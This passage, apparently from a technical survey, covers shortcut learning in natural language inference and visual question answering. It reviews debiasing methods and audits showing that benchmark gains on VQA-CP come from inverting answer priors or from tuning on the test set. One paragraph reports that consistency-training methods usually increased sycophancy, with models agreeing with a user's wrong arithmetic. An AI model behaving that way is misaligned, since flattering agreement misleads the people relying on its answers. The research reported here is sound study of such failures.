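| ESIM | 1% → 100% | 2% → 100% | 1% → 100% | 77.3% → 77.6% |
| SPINN | 2% → 90% | 6% → 100% | 11% → 100% | 67.0% → 63.9% |
| BERT | 16% → 100% | 4% → 100% | 16% → 100% | 84.1% → 84.4% |

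ESIM is the clearest case of a model that failed because its training data had not taught it the rule. It had no large-scale pretraining and almost never got a conflicting case right, yet the same architecture reached 100% when trained on different data, with no loss of accuracy on MNLI. DA's architecture ignores word order, which limited it to 26% on lexical overlap even with the added pairs. But it reached 100% on the constituent cases, where a single word such as "probably" or "unless" determines the answer.

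These scores show what the models can learn from 1,000 examples of each template. A model could reach 100% by memorising the right answer for each of the 30 templates, so a high score doesn't show that it has stopped using the heuristic in general.

### Leaving some constructions out

To check for memorisation, McCoy and colleagues trained each model five more times, each time leaving six of the 30 constructions out of the added pairs and testing the model on those six. The next table shows some of the results for BERT. The figure before each arrow is for training on MNLI alone, and the figure after it is for MNLI plus the remaining 24 HANS constructions.

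| Construction left out | Conflicting cases | Agreeing cases |
|---|---|---|
| Extra prepositional phrase (lexical overlap) | 25% → 97% | 100% → 100% |
| Relative clause (lexical overlap) | 18% → 84% | 99% → 100% |
| Opening adverb, such as "probably" or "certainly" | 8% → 84% | 100% → 96% |
| Clause after a verb, such as "said that" or "remembered that" | 22% → 98% | 99% → 43% |
| Clause after a linking word, such as "unless" or "because" | 50% → 100% | 100% → 3% |
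| Main clause beside a linking word | 0% → 17% | 100% → 97% |
| Conjunction (lexical overlap) | 39% → 8% | 77% → 100% |
| Passive | 0% → 0% | 100% → 0% |

The adverb results are good evidence of real transfer, because the added pairs contained no opening adverbs. BERT must already have encoded the difference between "probably" and "certainly", and training on the other constructions seems to have led it to use such differences for inference.

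On sentences with linking words such as "because", BERT went from accepting too many clauses to rejecting nearly all of them. Its accuracy on the conflicting cases rose from 50% to 100%, but it now wrongly rejects "The banker ran" after "Because the banker ran, the doctors saw the professors". Its average accuracy over the two kinds of case fell from 75% to about 52%.

For passives and conjunctions, the added training data lacked only one of the two labels at a time. When it included non-entailed passives but no entailed ones, BERT got 0% of the entailed passives right. McCoy and colleagues suggest that BERT had learned to treat every passive premise as a sign of non-entailment. In another run, the added data included entailed passives but no non-entailed ones, and BERT got 0% of the non-entailed passives right. In both runs, BERT learned a new heuristic from the added data, giving all passives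 the label of the passives it had trained on.

The average over all 15 conflicting constructions rose from 12% to 56% when BERT had not trained on them. The average over the 15 agreeing ones fell from 98% to 73%. Taking both together, accuracy went from 55% to 64%, where guessing gives 50%. So BERT did get better at telling the two kinds of pair apart, but much of the 44-point gain on conflicting cases came from a greater general tendency to answer "non-entailment". (Each figure comes from a single run, so the smaller changes in the table may be chance.)

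### How little data is enough

A model that reaches 100% accuracy on a construction after thousands of examples can learn it, but may have learned it from scratch. If a few examples are enough, the model probably had most of the knowledge already. Min and colleagues used this reasoning in their 2020 work on syntactic augmentation.

"Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics" (Min et al., 2020) added new examples to the MNLI data used to train BERT. Each example paired an MNLI sentence with a copy whose subject and object were swapped, and was labeled as non-entailment. Even the largest set of added examples was well under 1% of the size of MNLI. BERT's accuracy on pairs that test sensitivity to word order rose from 28% to 73%, and its accuracy on MNLI did not fall. It also improved on constructions that were not in the added examples.

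This suggests that BERT already had most of the syntactic knowledge it needed, but that training on MNLI had not taught it to use that knowledge for inference. These sentences came from MNLI rather than the HANS templates, so BERT couldn't rely on HANS's distinctive vocabulary to recognise when the new rule applied. BERT again did not improve on passives. It can learn them, since it got all of them right after training on both kinds, but it seems to need examples of passives to do so.

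### Training alongside a model of the heuristic

Someone has to write counterexamples, or at least a program that generates them. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, describe debiasing methods that use only the original training data. They first train a bias model, a weak classifier that sees only the features behind the heuristic, such as the share of hypothesis words that also occur in the premise. They then freeze it and train the main model together with it. In the simplest version, called a product of experts, the two models' log-probabilities for each label y are added:

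log combined(y) = log main(y) + log bias(y) + constant,

where the constant makes the combined probabilities sum to 1. Training reduces the loss of the combined prediction but changes only the main model. For testing, the researchers drop the bias model and let the main model answer alone.

Suppose a pair has full overlap and, for simplicity, there are only two labels. The bias model gives entailment a probability of 0.9 and the main model gives it 0.5, so the combined probability is 0.9. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability of the right label, so it is 0.105 if entailment is right and 2.303 if it is wrong. Without the bias model, the loss would be 0.693 either way.

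The effect on learning is easier to see from the size of the correction that each pair makes to the main model's log-odds (the logarithm of the odds it gives entailment). This correction equals the error in the combined probability. It is 0.1 if entailment is right and 0.9 if it is wrong, whereas ordinary training would correct by 0.5 in both cases. Now suppose that there are ten such pairs and nine of them are entailed, about the same proportion as in MNLI:

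| Training | Total correction towards entailment | Total correction away from it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9 × 0.5 = 4.5 | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 |
| Product of experts | 9 × 0.1 = 0.9 | 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 |

Ordinary training teaches the main model to link overlap with entailment. In the product of experts, the bias model already accounts for this link, so the corrections cancel out. The main model can reduce the loss further only by learning how the one conflicting pair differs from the other nine, which is why most of the learning comes from conflicting cases.

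If the main model can't find any difference, it will stay at 0.5 on these pairs, so the method can remove a heuristic without replacing it with a better rule. It also requires the researcher to know the heuristic in advance, or at least to have a bias model that captures it.

Adding log-probabilities also rests on an assumption. It is justified if the two models' evidence is independent once the label is known (and the labels are equally common). That can't be quite true of word overlap, because a competent reader also has to notice which words the sentences share. Clark and colleagues therefore proposed a variant, the learned-mixin, which gives the bias model a different weight for each pair:

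log combined(y) = log main(y) + g · log bias(y) + constant.

The weight g is never negative and is computed from the main model's internal state by a function learned during training. In the example, g = 1 gives the product of experts. With g = 0.5, the combined probability of entailment is 0.75, and the losses are 0.288 and 1.386. With g = 0, the bias model has no effect, so training is the same as ordinary training. To keep g from moving towards 0, Clark and colleagues also tried penalising the entropy of the weighted bias prediction, which is highest when g = 0. They used these methods on both VQA-CP and HANS.

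### Finding the heuristics automatically

*UNMASK* tried to remove the need to know the heuristic in advance. It showed GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, batches of MNLI pairs without their labels. The model suggested surface patterns that might correlate with a label and wrote a line of code to detect each one. Filtering reduced 625 suggestions to ten patterns that were linked to a label in two separate samples. Three of the ten are versions of word overlap, and most of the others involve words like "never" and "no".

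To find out which patterns a trained model uses, researchers had GPT-4o edit premise-hypothesis pairs to remove a pattern while keeping the right answer the same. They then measured how much the model's probability for the label linked to that pattern changed. For BERT, removing the three overlap patterns lowered the probability of entailment by 11 to 15 percentage points. They concluded that BERT uses nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa uses six.

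The pattern with the strongest link in the data, a word like "always" in the premise and one like "never" in the hypothesis, was the one that failed the test for both models. The failure may be due more to the small sample than to the models. The test had only 27 examples of the pattern, and the average change was 7.4 points, almost as large as the 7.9 points for ordinary negation, which passed.

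Next, they gave the patterns to a bias model and trained BERT and RoBERTa with a product of experts. These are the means and standard deviations over three random seeds:

| Conflicting cases in HANS | BERT, ordinary | BERT, product of experts | RoBERTa, ordinary | RoBERTa, product of experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 9.5% ± 9.8 | 54.3% ± 18.9 | 80.5% ± 5.5 | 88.4% ± 2.9 |
| Subsequence | 1.4% ± 1.2 | 15.3% ± 2.7 | 30.2% ± 6.7 | 36.4% ± 5.1 |
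| Constituent | 5.3% ± 0.9 | 29.0% ± 1.9 | 40.7% ± 4.4 | 52.0% ± 4.4 |

BERT's MNLI accuracy stayed within 1.2 points of ordinary training. A score of 54.3% is close to what guessing would give, but BERT wasn't guessing, because it still got nearly all the agreeing cases right. (*UNMASK* puts this above 97%, although its overall HANS score for BERT implies about 95%.)

The improvement on lexical overlap is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. With three seeds, the 45-point difference has a standard error of about 12 points. The baseline is also low. When McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned BERT 100 times in the ordinary way, it averaged 28% on these cases, and the best run scored 55%. The product of experts therefore raises an average run to about the level of their best run. RoBERTa does much better than that without debiasing, which suggests that more pretraining helps more than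 changing the loss.

*UNMASK* also repeated the editing test after debiasing. The product of experts reduced the average effect of removing a pattern by 52%, with a standard deviation of 23 points across seeds. Another method, which fine-tunes the whole model further on data balanced between pairs with and without each pattern, reduced it by 62% and varied much less across seeds. But that method scored 27.2% on the conflicting lexical overlap cases, half the product of experts' score. A model can therefore depend less on the listed patterns and still do worse on HANS. One reason may be that only three of the nine patterns in the average concern overlap. Another may be that a model that no longer relies on overlap still needs some way to work out who did what to whom.

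### Training on a model's own output

Training data can also strengthen a heuristic. In *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, Zhang and Pavlick (2025) expected this to happen when a language model is trained on text from another copy of itself. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama-2-7B to write MNLI-like pairs. They then took other copies, trained on between 0 and 391,722 real MNLI pairs, and trained them further on up to 73,080 of the synthetic pairs.

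Synthetic data did not consistently lower HANS scores. Only one of the six starting points clearly showed the expected pattern of a higher MNLI score with a lower HANS score. In most settings, though, additional real pairs raised HANS scores more, or lowered them less, than synthetic pairs did.

This may be because the heuristic is right about as often in the synthetic pairs as in MNLI. By their counts, full overlap is more than twice as common in the synthetic pairs (1.5% of pairs against 0.6%), but 92% of the synthetic pairs with full overlap are entailed, compared with 90% in MNLI.

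As a check, Zhang and Pavlick also selected synthetic pairs so that every entailed pair had full overlap and no other pair did. Accuracy on the conflicting lexical overlap cases then fell towards zero. This selection reverses the HANS augmentation. Because the same generator wrote both sets of synthetic pairs, the result strengthens the case that the link between overlap and label in the data drives the behaviour.

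Some training methods use a model's own answers without new labels. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, studied methods that train a model to agree with itself, for example by having it revise its answers and then training it on the revisions. They first induced several faults in open models. One was a spurious correlation in restaurant reviews, where mentions of "ambiance" went with ratings of 3 or 4 in training. They reversed this link in the test.

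Across 173 runs with five such methods, reliance on the correlation decreased in 50% of runs and changed by less than 4 points on average. The same methods usually increased sycophancy (here, agreeing with a user's wrong arithmetic), which decreased in only 25% of runs.

Self-agreement unsurprisingly has no systematic effect on a spurious correlation, because a model can follow one consistently and its own answers contain no information about which feature the task calls for. Africa and Mani also tested two methods that add some of this information. Both train the model to respond the same way to paired prompts, one with a misleading cue and one without. Matching the model's internal activations increased reliance on the correlation by 9.5 points on average, while matching its answers reduced it by 13.2 points. But matching answers reduced reliance in only 14 of 20 runs, which could easily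 be chance.

### Stating the rule in words

If the data can't settle which rule is right, someone can simply tell the model. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, write two short instructions for each task. A positive one describes the intended rule, and a negative one describes the heuristic. For each training example they compute the loss three times: with no instruction (L₀), with the positive one (L₊) and with the negative one (L₋). Training then minimises

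L₀ + λ(L₊ − γL₋),

where λ sets the weight of the instructions and γ is 0.1. The minus sign rewards the model for being *less* likely to give the right answer when the instruction tells it to use the heuristic. At test time the model sees neither instruction.

The experiments used two open models from 2024, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and only 1,000 training examples from MNLI. Accuracy on the conflicting cases in HANS rose from 39.2% to 47.5% for Llama and from 45.1% to 50.3% for Qwen. Accuracy on the agreeing cases fell by about a percentage point or less, so the models did not just switch to answering "non-entailment". Putting the positive instruction in front of every training example, with the ordinary loss, gave accuracies on the conflicting cases of 42.3% for Llama and 43.4% for Qwen.

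These gains are modest given how closely the instructions match the test. The positive one lists word overlap, subsequences and constituents as bad reasons for answering "entailment", and HANS was built so that these three heuristics fail. Gao and colleagues also don't report the spread across seeds, and differences of 5 to 8 points would mean little for BERT.

A medical experiment in the same work measures reliance on a cue more directly. The model chose among five diagnoses, and half of the training cases included an early suggestion, which was right 70% of the time. Each test case appeared once without a suggestion and once with a misleading one. After ordinary training, the misleading suggestion lowered accuracy from 65.8% to 37.0%. With the two instructions in the loss, the drop was from 68.2% to 45.2%. The drop therefore shrank from 28.8 to 23.0 points, so most of the reliance on the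 suggestion remained.

### Telling the intended rule from a new heuristic

Gao and colleagues also built an arithmetic task in which a model's answers show which rule it learned. Every training example has two inputs, y − 2 and y + 2, and the answer y, so a model can get the answer by adding 2 to the first input or subtracting 2 from the second. The test uses inputs that don't differ by 4. For 17 and 5, a model that learned the first rule answers 19, and one that learned the second answers 3. After ordinary training, Llama followed the first rule 65.3% of the time and the second 34.7%. With instructions favouring one rule, it followed that rule in 96.3% or 100% of cases, depending on the rule.

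HANS is less informative because it has only two labels, so very different rules can give the same answer. Matched pairs help. The premise "The senators were helped by the managers" entails "The managers helped the senators" but not "The senators helped the managers". Any rule that gives all passives the same label gets one of the two hypotheses wrong. A tester can therefore count a pair as correct only if the model labels both hypotheses correctly.

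Even without matched premises, the two separate accuracies set upper and lower limits on this joint score. If a is accuracy on agreeing cases and c is accuracy on conflicting ones, the share of pairs with both answers right lies between a + c − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and the smaller of a and c. For BERT on the constructions left out of its training, the joint score would be at least 97% for extra prepositional phrases and at least 80% for opening adverbs. It would be at most 3% for clauses after a linking word, even though BERT got 100% of the conflicting cases right.

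A model could still pass such a test with a set of narrow rules, one for each construction. To check for this, McCoy and colleagues returned to the comparisons from outside HANS, such as the cat that is "not more nasty than the dog". Training BERT on the full set of HANS-like pairs raised its accuracy on the short conflicting comparisons from 28% to 73% (the match with Min and colleagues' figures is a coincidence). BERT still got every agreeing comparison right, so the gain can't come from a general shift towards predicting "non-entailment".

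On long comparisons, however, accuracy on conflicting cases rose only from 26% to 33%. McCoy and colleagues suspect this is because most HANS sentences are short. If they are right, BERT learned something that carries over to a new construction and new words but, unlike the intended rule, depends on sentence length.

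## Audits of VQA-CP: high scores without better use of the image

Debiasing methods also raised scores on VQA-CP, sometimes by a lot. UpDn, the object-based model that most of these methods build on, gets about 40% on the test set after ordinary training. Adding Clark and colleagues' learned-mixin with its entropy penalty raises this to 52%. Such a rise does not necessarily mean that the model uses the image better. However, *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of multimodal tests, says that drops on VQA-CP "directly reveal the extent of shortcut learning", which would mean that a smaller drop shows less shortcut learning.

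In *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, Teney, Kafle and colleagues showed that a program can score well on much of VQA-CP without looking at the image. They also criticised three common practices. Most methods exploited the known construction of the split, nearly all researchers tuned their models on the OOD test set, and they measured ID accuracy on a second copy of the model, retrained on VQA v2. Teney and colleagues call this an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being good once people target it.

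### Answering by inverting the training frequencies

Agrawal and colleagues split the data so that the common training answers for a question type are rare in the test set, and vice versa. Suppose 80% of the answers to a type of yes/no question are "yes" in training and 20% are "yes" in the test set. A program that looks only at the question type and picks answers at random according to their training frequencies is right with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32.

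If the program instead picks answers with probability proportional to the inverse of their training frequency, the weights are 1/0.8 = 1.25 for "yes" and 1/0.2 = 5 for "no". It then answers "yes" 20% of the time and is right with probability 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68. (Always answering "no", the rarer answer in training, would be right 80% of the time.) On new questions drawn like the training questions, accuracy is 32% with this weighting and 68% without it.

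Teney and colleagues ran both programs on the real data. They also tried two changes to UpDn. The first, masking, deletes the model's top answer at test time and gives the second one instead. The second is a random-image regulariser, an extra term in the loss. The model trains on each question with its own image and again with a random one, and minimises

L(question, own image) + λ · P(right answer | question, random image),

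where L is the ordinary loss and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The reasoning is that a random image provides no evidence, so any confidence in the right answer must come from the question. But if 80% of the right answers are "yes", the expected penalty is 0.8 times the probability of "yes" plus 0.2 times the probability of "no", and the model makes it smallest by always answering "no". With a large λ, the regulariser teaches the same inversion as the random program.

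In the table, the ID column shows scores on 8,000 questions held out from VQA-CP's training set, and the next four columns show scores on its test set. The last column shows scores for a separate copy of each model, trained and tested on VQA v2.

| Method | ID | OOD | Yes/no | Number | Other | VQA v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 37.62% | 10.44% | 25.87% | 9.27% | 2.57% | 31.98% |
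| Random answers, inverted | 24.35% | 31.81% | 83.25% | 49.30% | 0.02% | 27.52% |
| UpDn | 64.73% | 38.82% | 42.98% | 12.18% | 43.95% | 59.93% |
| UpDn, top answer masked | 30.90% | 40.61% | 82.44% | 27.63% | 22.26% | 31.84% |
| UpDn, random images, λ = 5 | 59.28% | 51.15% | 75.06% | 24.30% | 45.99% | 59.22% |
| UpDn, random images, λ = 12 | 54.24% | 55.37% | 83.89% | 41.60% | 44.20% | 57.24% |
| RUBi | – | 47.11% | 68.65% | 20.28% | 43.18% | 61.16% |
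| Learned-mixin | – | 48.78% | 72.78% | 14.61% | 45.58% | 63.26% |
| Learned-mixin, entropy penalty | – | 52.01% | 72.58% | 31.12% | 46.97% | 56.35% |
| Gradient supervision | 62.4% | 46.8% | 64.5% | 15.3% | 45.9% | 46.2% |

The last four rows show published methods. RUBi uses a question-only model during training to reduce what the main model learns from the question alone, and gradient supervision trains on counterfactual examples. None of the four matches the inverted random answers on yes/no or number questions. Masking raises UpDn's yes/no score from 42.98% to 82.44% but cuts its in-distribution accuracy by more than half.

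The scores in the table imply that about 29% of the test questions are yes/no questions, 15% are number questions and 56% are "other". With λ = 12, the regulariser raises UpDn's overall score by 16.6 points, of which 11.9 come from yes/no questions, 4.5 from number questions and 0.1 from "other" questions. The learned-mixin with its entropy penalty scores 13.2 points higher than UpDn, and 11.5 of those points come from yes/no and number questions.

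This doesn't prove that the learned-mixin inverts the priors. UpDn gets 79% of the yes/no questions right on held-back data, so a model that used the image equally well and had no priors to mislead it might score 73% on the test. The evidence is clearer for the regulariser with λ = 12, which scores 83.89% on yes/no questions in the test but 64.22% on held-back ones. Better use of the image can't explain why a model does so much better on the unfamiliar distribution. Its overall gap is −1.1 points, which would look like complete robustness if judged alone.

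A simple classifier can tell from the question, with more than 99% accuracy, whether the answer will be yes/no, a number or something else. Teney and colleagues point out that a developer could therefore send the first two kinds of question to the inverted random program and only the third to a real model. If the real model got 48% on the "other" questions, the combination would score about 58%, well above every published method in the table, while ignoring the image on 44% of the questions.

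### Tuning on the test set and retraining on VQA v2

Developers normally use a validation set to choose settings such as λ and to decide when to stop training, and they keep the test set for the final measurement. VQA-CP has no official validation set, and nearly all of its users made these choices on the test set. Tuning on the test set can produce the inversion unintentionally. A researcher who picks λ by overall test accuracy will choose 12, because the gains on yes/no and number questions dominate the total, and this choice reduces ID accuracy by 10.5 points. Picking λ by accuracy on "other" questions gives 5, which reduces ID accuracy by 5.5 points.

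Retraining then hides most of the damage. With λ = 12, accuracy on VQA v2 is only 2.7 points below UpDn's, because "yes" and "no" are about equally common there and the regulariser has little to invert. But masking the top answer ruins the VQA v2 score too, and the learned-mixin's entropy penalty lowers it by 7 points.

Teney and colleagues recommend testing the same trained model on held-back training questions and on the OOD test set. They also advise judging methods by the "other" questions alone, where guessing scores close to zero. Gains on those questions are far smaller than 13 points. When Teney and colleagues trained only on them, the best setting of the regulariser raised OOD accuracy from 45.96% to 47.95% and lowered ID accuracy by 2.25 points. An earlier method, unshuffling, gained 4.7 points OOD and lost 0.8 ID, and gradient supervision gained 1.4 on both. (Teney co-authored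 both methods.) These gains are more believable as improvements in generalisation because a model can't easily get them by avoiding common answers.

### Grounding methods that work with the wrong regions

Some methods for VQA-CP, including HINT and SCR, are designed to improve visual grounding, meaning that the model bases its answer on the relevant part of the image. Both compute an answer's sensitivity to each image region, which is how much a small change in the region would change the answer's probability. HINT trains the model to rank regions in the same order as human attention maps. SCR identifies important regions from people's written explanations and penalises the model if an unimportant region affects the right answer more than an important one. Each method raised UpDn's score on VQA-CP by 8 to 10 points.

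Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, repeated the training with the wrong regions. In one version they reversed the importance scores, so the model learned to depend on irrelevant regions. In two others they assigned the scores at random, either once or again on each pass through the data. The table gives averages over five runs. When trained without importance scores, UpDn scored 40.1% on VQA-CP and 64.4% on VQA v2.

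| Regions favoured in training | HINT: VQA-CP | HINT: VQA v2 | SCR: VQA-CP | SCR: VQA v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 48.2% | 61.3% | 49.1% | 61.3% |
| Irrelevant | 48.0% | 60.3% | 49.2% | 59.1% |
| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 59.5% | 49.1% | 61.4% |
| Random, redrawn | 48.1% | 59.4% | 49.2% | 61.5% |

Training the model to focus on relevant image regions, rather than irrelevant ones, makes no difference to its VQA-CP score. In every version, accuracy on the VQA-CP training questions fell from 84.0% to between 69.6% and 75.9%. Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the methods work by making the model forget the training priors.

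One audit trained a model with a penalty that contains no information about images. The penalty pushes the score of every possible answer, including the right one, towards zero, and has the same weight as the ordinary loss. Accuracy on VQA-CP was 48.9% when the penalty was applied to a fixed 1% of the data and 48.2% when it was applied to all the data. The second result is odd because a model that fitted the combined loss perfectly would still put the same answer first. If an answer is right with probability a, that loss is smallest when the model gives it a score of a/2, so the model would simply halve all its scores. The 8-point gain must therefore depend on how training proceeds and when it stops.

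Teney and colleagues noticed another possible reason for HINT's and SCR's gains. People had annotated only some of the training questions, and the answers to those questions happen to be distributed more like the test answers. Extra training on them could help regardless of which image regions the method favours. This is probably not the main cause, since applying the penalty to all the data works nearly as well.

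The human annotations did have some effect. HINT lost less accuracy on VQA v2 when trained on the relevant regions than when trained on the others. When models trained on relevant regions answered correctly, the most influential region was among the three most relevant more often than in the other versions, but this was true of only 30% of HINT's correct answers and 20% of SCR's.

Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, defend visual grounding as a general approach. They point out that the object detector often fails to capture what a question asks about, so a method may train the model to look at features that don't contain the answer. When they corrected for this, grounding methods became much more effective. This is a good reason to keep working on grounding, but it doesn't change the explanation of the earlier gains, because HINT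 and SCR achieved them with the uncorrected features.

### Choosing a model when the test distribution is unknown

Held-back training questions can measure ID accuracy, but they are poor for choosing between models because a model that follows the heuristic does well on them. *WOODS* (2022), a set of OOD benchmarks for time series, makes this objection to ID validation in general. *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization* (2024) defends choosing models on data from the test distribution. It argues that developers can usually label a few such examples, and that nobody should deploy a model in a new setting without checking it there.

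This is sensible advice for a developer who knows where the model will run, but it doesn't justify the VQA-CP results, since an OOD benchmark is supposed to test how a method copes with a shift its designers haven't seen. In *Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut*, Si, Meng and colleagues (2022) measured how much the data used for model selection matters. On their own OOD tests, a debiasing method called SSL scored 47.32% when they chose the model on the test data, slightly ahead of plain UpDn at 47.08%. When they chose on ID data, the ranking reversed, with SSL falling to 45.62% and UpDn only to 46.80%.

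One compromise is to alter the images in an ordinary validation set to create an artificial shift. *Crafting Distribution Shifts for Validation and Training in Single Source Domain Generalization* (2024) reports that accuracy on the altered images was a better basis for choosing image classifiers than accuracy on the originals. Another compromise, for a known heuristic, is to give more weight to the validation examples on which it fails, if there are enough of them.

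*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared correction methods for image classifiers with only 800 training and 200 validation images. One task was to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities. In one version, 98% of the blond people were women, which left eight blond men for training and two for validation. Delzer and Bender chose models by their average accuracy over the four combinations of hair colour and gender, so each of the two validation photographs of blond men accounted for 12.5 percentage points of that average.

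A model that is right about half of all blond men will get both photographs right a quarter of the time. If someone tries 20 such models and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets both right is 99.7%, and that model will look excellent. One method in the experiment removes the direction that represents gender from the classifier's internal state, at a layer the developer must choose. Validation accuracy was highest at layer 1, but test accuracy was highest at layer 6.

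Validation was also misleading on a medical dataset of ovarian follicles, although its smallest group made up about 8% of the images rather than 1%. The same method scored 76.6% on the test with the settings that did best in validation. Changing only how the direction was computed would have given 81.1%. These datasets are small and are not VQA datasets, but any OOD validation set of rare cases will have the same problem unless it is large.

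### Rare answers, counterexamples and nine kinds of shortcut

Three newer tests avoid VQA-CP's artificial training data. Kervadec and colleagues built GQA-OOD from GQA, Hudson and Manning's dataset of automatically generated questions about real photographs. GQA-OOD groups the questions by type and subject, so questions about the colour of roses and the colour of violets are in different groups. It keeps only the groups whose answers are unevenly distributed. An answer is in the "tail" of its group if it occurs at most 1.2 times as often as the group's average answer, and in the "head" otherwise. "Blue" would be a tail answer for roses and a head answer for violets.

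Models train on the ordinary GQA training set, and each trained model gets a separate score for each part. The validation set has 17,163 tail questions, enough to avoid Delzer and Bender's problem.

Kervadec and colleagues trained UpDn on two versions of GQA, one with a more uneven distribution of answers than the other, to check that accuracy on rare answers (the tail) responds to bias. The two models differed by 0.9 points in overall accuracy, but by 3.5 points on the tail and by 6.3 under their strictest definition of a rare answer.

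VQA-CE (for "counterexamples") also covers heuristics that use the image. *Beyond Question-Based Biases* (Dancette, Cadène and colleagues, 2021) searched the VQA v2 training set for simple rules that predict an answer from a few question words and detected objects. One rule is to answer "tennis" if the question contains "what" and "sport" and the image contains a racket. It is right for 98% of the 667 training questions it applies to, but wrong for "What sport field is in the background?" when the field is a soccer pitch.

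The search found about 1.1 million such rules, about 90% of which combine words and objects. The test consists of the 63,298 validation questions that have at least one applicable rule but for which every applicable rule gives the wrong answer. Any model trained on VQA v2 can be evaluated on it without retraining.

Si and colleagues built VQA-VS by randomly dividing the VQA v2 data into training, validation and test parts. They then applied the rare-answer procedure of GQA-OOD to the test part nine times, each time grouping the questions by a different feature, such as the question type, a keyword, an object in the image or a combination of these. The nine resulting sets overlap. For example, 79% of the questions in the question-type set are also in the object set.

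The next table shows how much debiasing methods changed accuracy on each test, in percentage points.

| Method | VQA-CP | GQA-OOD, tail | VQA-CE | VQA-VS, mean of nine sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RUBi | +4.5 | −6.4 | −1.7 | −3.9 |
| Learned-mixin | +12.3 | −9.9 | +0.4 | −1.0 |
| Penalty on all scores (Shrestha and colleagues) | +8.8 | – | −0.7 | – |
| Random images (Teney and colleagues) | +15.6 | – | +0.5 | – |
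| SSL | +16.0 | – | – | −1.2 |

The changes are relative to UpDn, except that Si and colleagues tested RUBi on a different base model. RUBi raised that model's VQA-CP score by 10.9 points. The learned-mixin results include the entropy penalty in every column except GQA-OOD, where Kervadec and colleagues got better results without it.

None of the debiasing methods' gains on VQA-CP carries over to the other tests. The small changes on VQA-CE can be explained by VQA v2 being more balanced than VQA-CP's training part, which gives the methods less to correct. That doesn't explain the losses on GQA-OOD and VQA-VS, which test rare answers and show that the methods made models worse at giving them. One of the nine VQA-VS sets groups questions by type, as VQA-CP does, so debiasing should help there. The learned-mixin gained 0.9 points on that set, but LPF, a method that reduces learning from frequent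 examples, lost 3.9 points at the setting that raised its VQA-CP score by 14.

Kervadec and colleagues found a clue to the reason when they kept RUBi's question-only branch at test time instead of dropping it. Tail accuracy rose from 35.7% back to 42.1%, matching plain UpDn. RUBi had evidently removed information from the main model that was useful for rare answers too. For instance, a question limits what kind of answer makes sense, and a model needs that information whether the right answer is common or rare.

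The gap again gives the wrong impression. GQA-OOD reports a relative gap,

Δ = (head accuracy − tail accuracy) / tail accuracy.

For UpDn, the gap between head and tail accuracy, relative to tail accuracy, is (49.1 − 42.1)/42.1, or 16.6%. With the learned-mixin it shrinks to (35.9 − 32.2)/32.2, or 11.5%, although the model has lost 13 points of accuracy on the head and 10 on the tail. The learned-mixin also narrows the gap on VQA-VS, where Si and colleagues recommend the difference between ID and OOD accuracy as a measure of robustness. That difference falls from 18.4 to 11.0 points because ID accuracy drops more than OOD accuracy does, so a smaller gap is an improvement only if OOD accuracy has not fallen.

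Better image features and more pretraining raised scores on VQA-VS and VQA-CE, where debiasing did little or nothing. LXMERT, a model with large-scale pretraining on images and text, scored higher than UpDn and all its debiased versions on each of the nine VQA-VS sets, with a mean of 53.7% against 46.8% for UpDn. On VQA-CP it scored 47.2%, below the learned-mixin and SSL, so anyone choosing by VQA-CP would have picked a model that did worse on VQA-VS. ViLBERT, which is also pretrained, gained 5.3 points over UpDn on VQA-CE, ten times the gain of the best debiasing method.

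Kervadec and colleagues also trained a model that received a correct list of the objects in each image instead of a detector's output. Its accuracy hardly depended on how rare the answer was, while the accuracy of ordinary models fell steeply for the rarest answers. This fits the Bayesian account of priors, in which a model falls back on the usual answer when its visual information is unclear. Part of the apparent reliance on priors may therefore come from poor object recognition, which changing the loss would not fix.

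The newer tests have weaknesses too. UpDn scores 63.5% on all VQA v2 validation questions and 33.9% on the VQA-CE counterexamples, but much of that drop may be unrelated to heuristics, because the counterexamples exclude most yes/no questions and are mostly "what", "where" and "why" questions with many possible answers. Some counterexamples also exist only because the detector made a mistake, such as labelling a scooter as a skateboard.

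Dancette and colleagues have more direct evidence in a few cases. UpDn and ViLBERT answered "skateboarding" to all 31 validation questions that contained "what", "this" and "sport" and whose image showed a skateboard, including the four for which that answer was wrong. But Dancette and colleagues chose this rule because it matched the models' answers so well, and among a million rules, some close matches on a few dozen questions are to be expected.

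Researchers still use VQA-CP. *Integrating Object Interaction Self-Attention and GAN-Based Debiasing for Visual Question Answering* (2025) describes its two versions as the main benchmarks for studying bias in VQA. In October 2026 Zhao and Jiang tested a new method on both versions and on GQA-OOD. Their method trains separate bias models for yes/no, number and other questions, and they acknowledge that it lowers accuracy on VQA v2.

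They also observe that the overall gains of recent methods aimed at visual or multimodal bias come from counting questions. They attribute this to the methods repairing the distorted image features that they found lead UpDn to answer "2" so often. But a model that had only learned to avoid "2" would also improve on these questions. Accuracy on held-back counting questions, for which "2" is still the usual answer, would distinguish the two explanations, because it should hold steady if the features were repaired and fall if the model only avoids "2".

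## Tests of large language models on HANS and its successors

Nearly all the HANS scores so far come from models trained on MNLI, including the Llama-2 models that Zhang and Pavlick fine-tuned. But people mostly use large language models by describing the task in a prompt, without changing the model's weights. MNLI accuracy is then no longer clearly in-distribution accuracy, because the model was trained on a vast collection of text that its developer usually keeps private. That text may include MNLI, HANS (public since 2019), both or neither.

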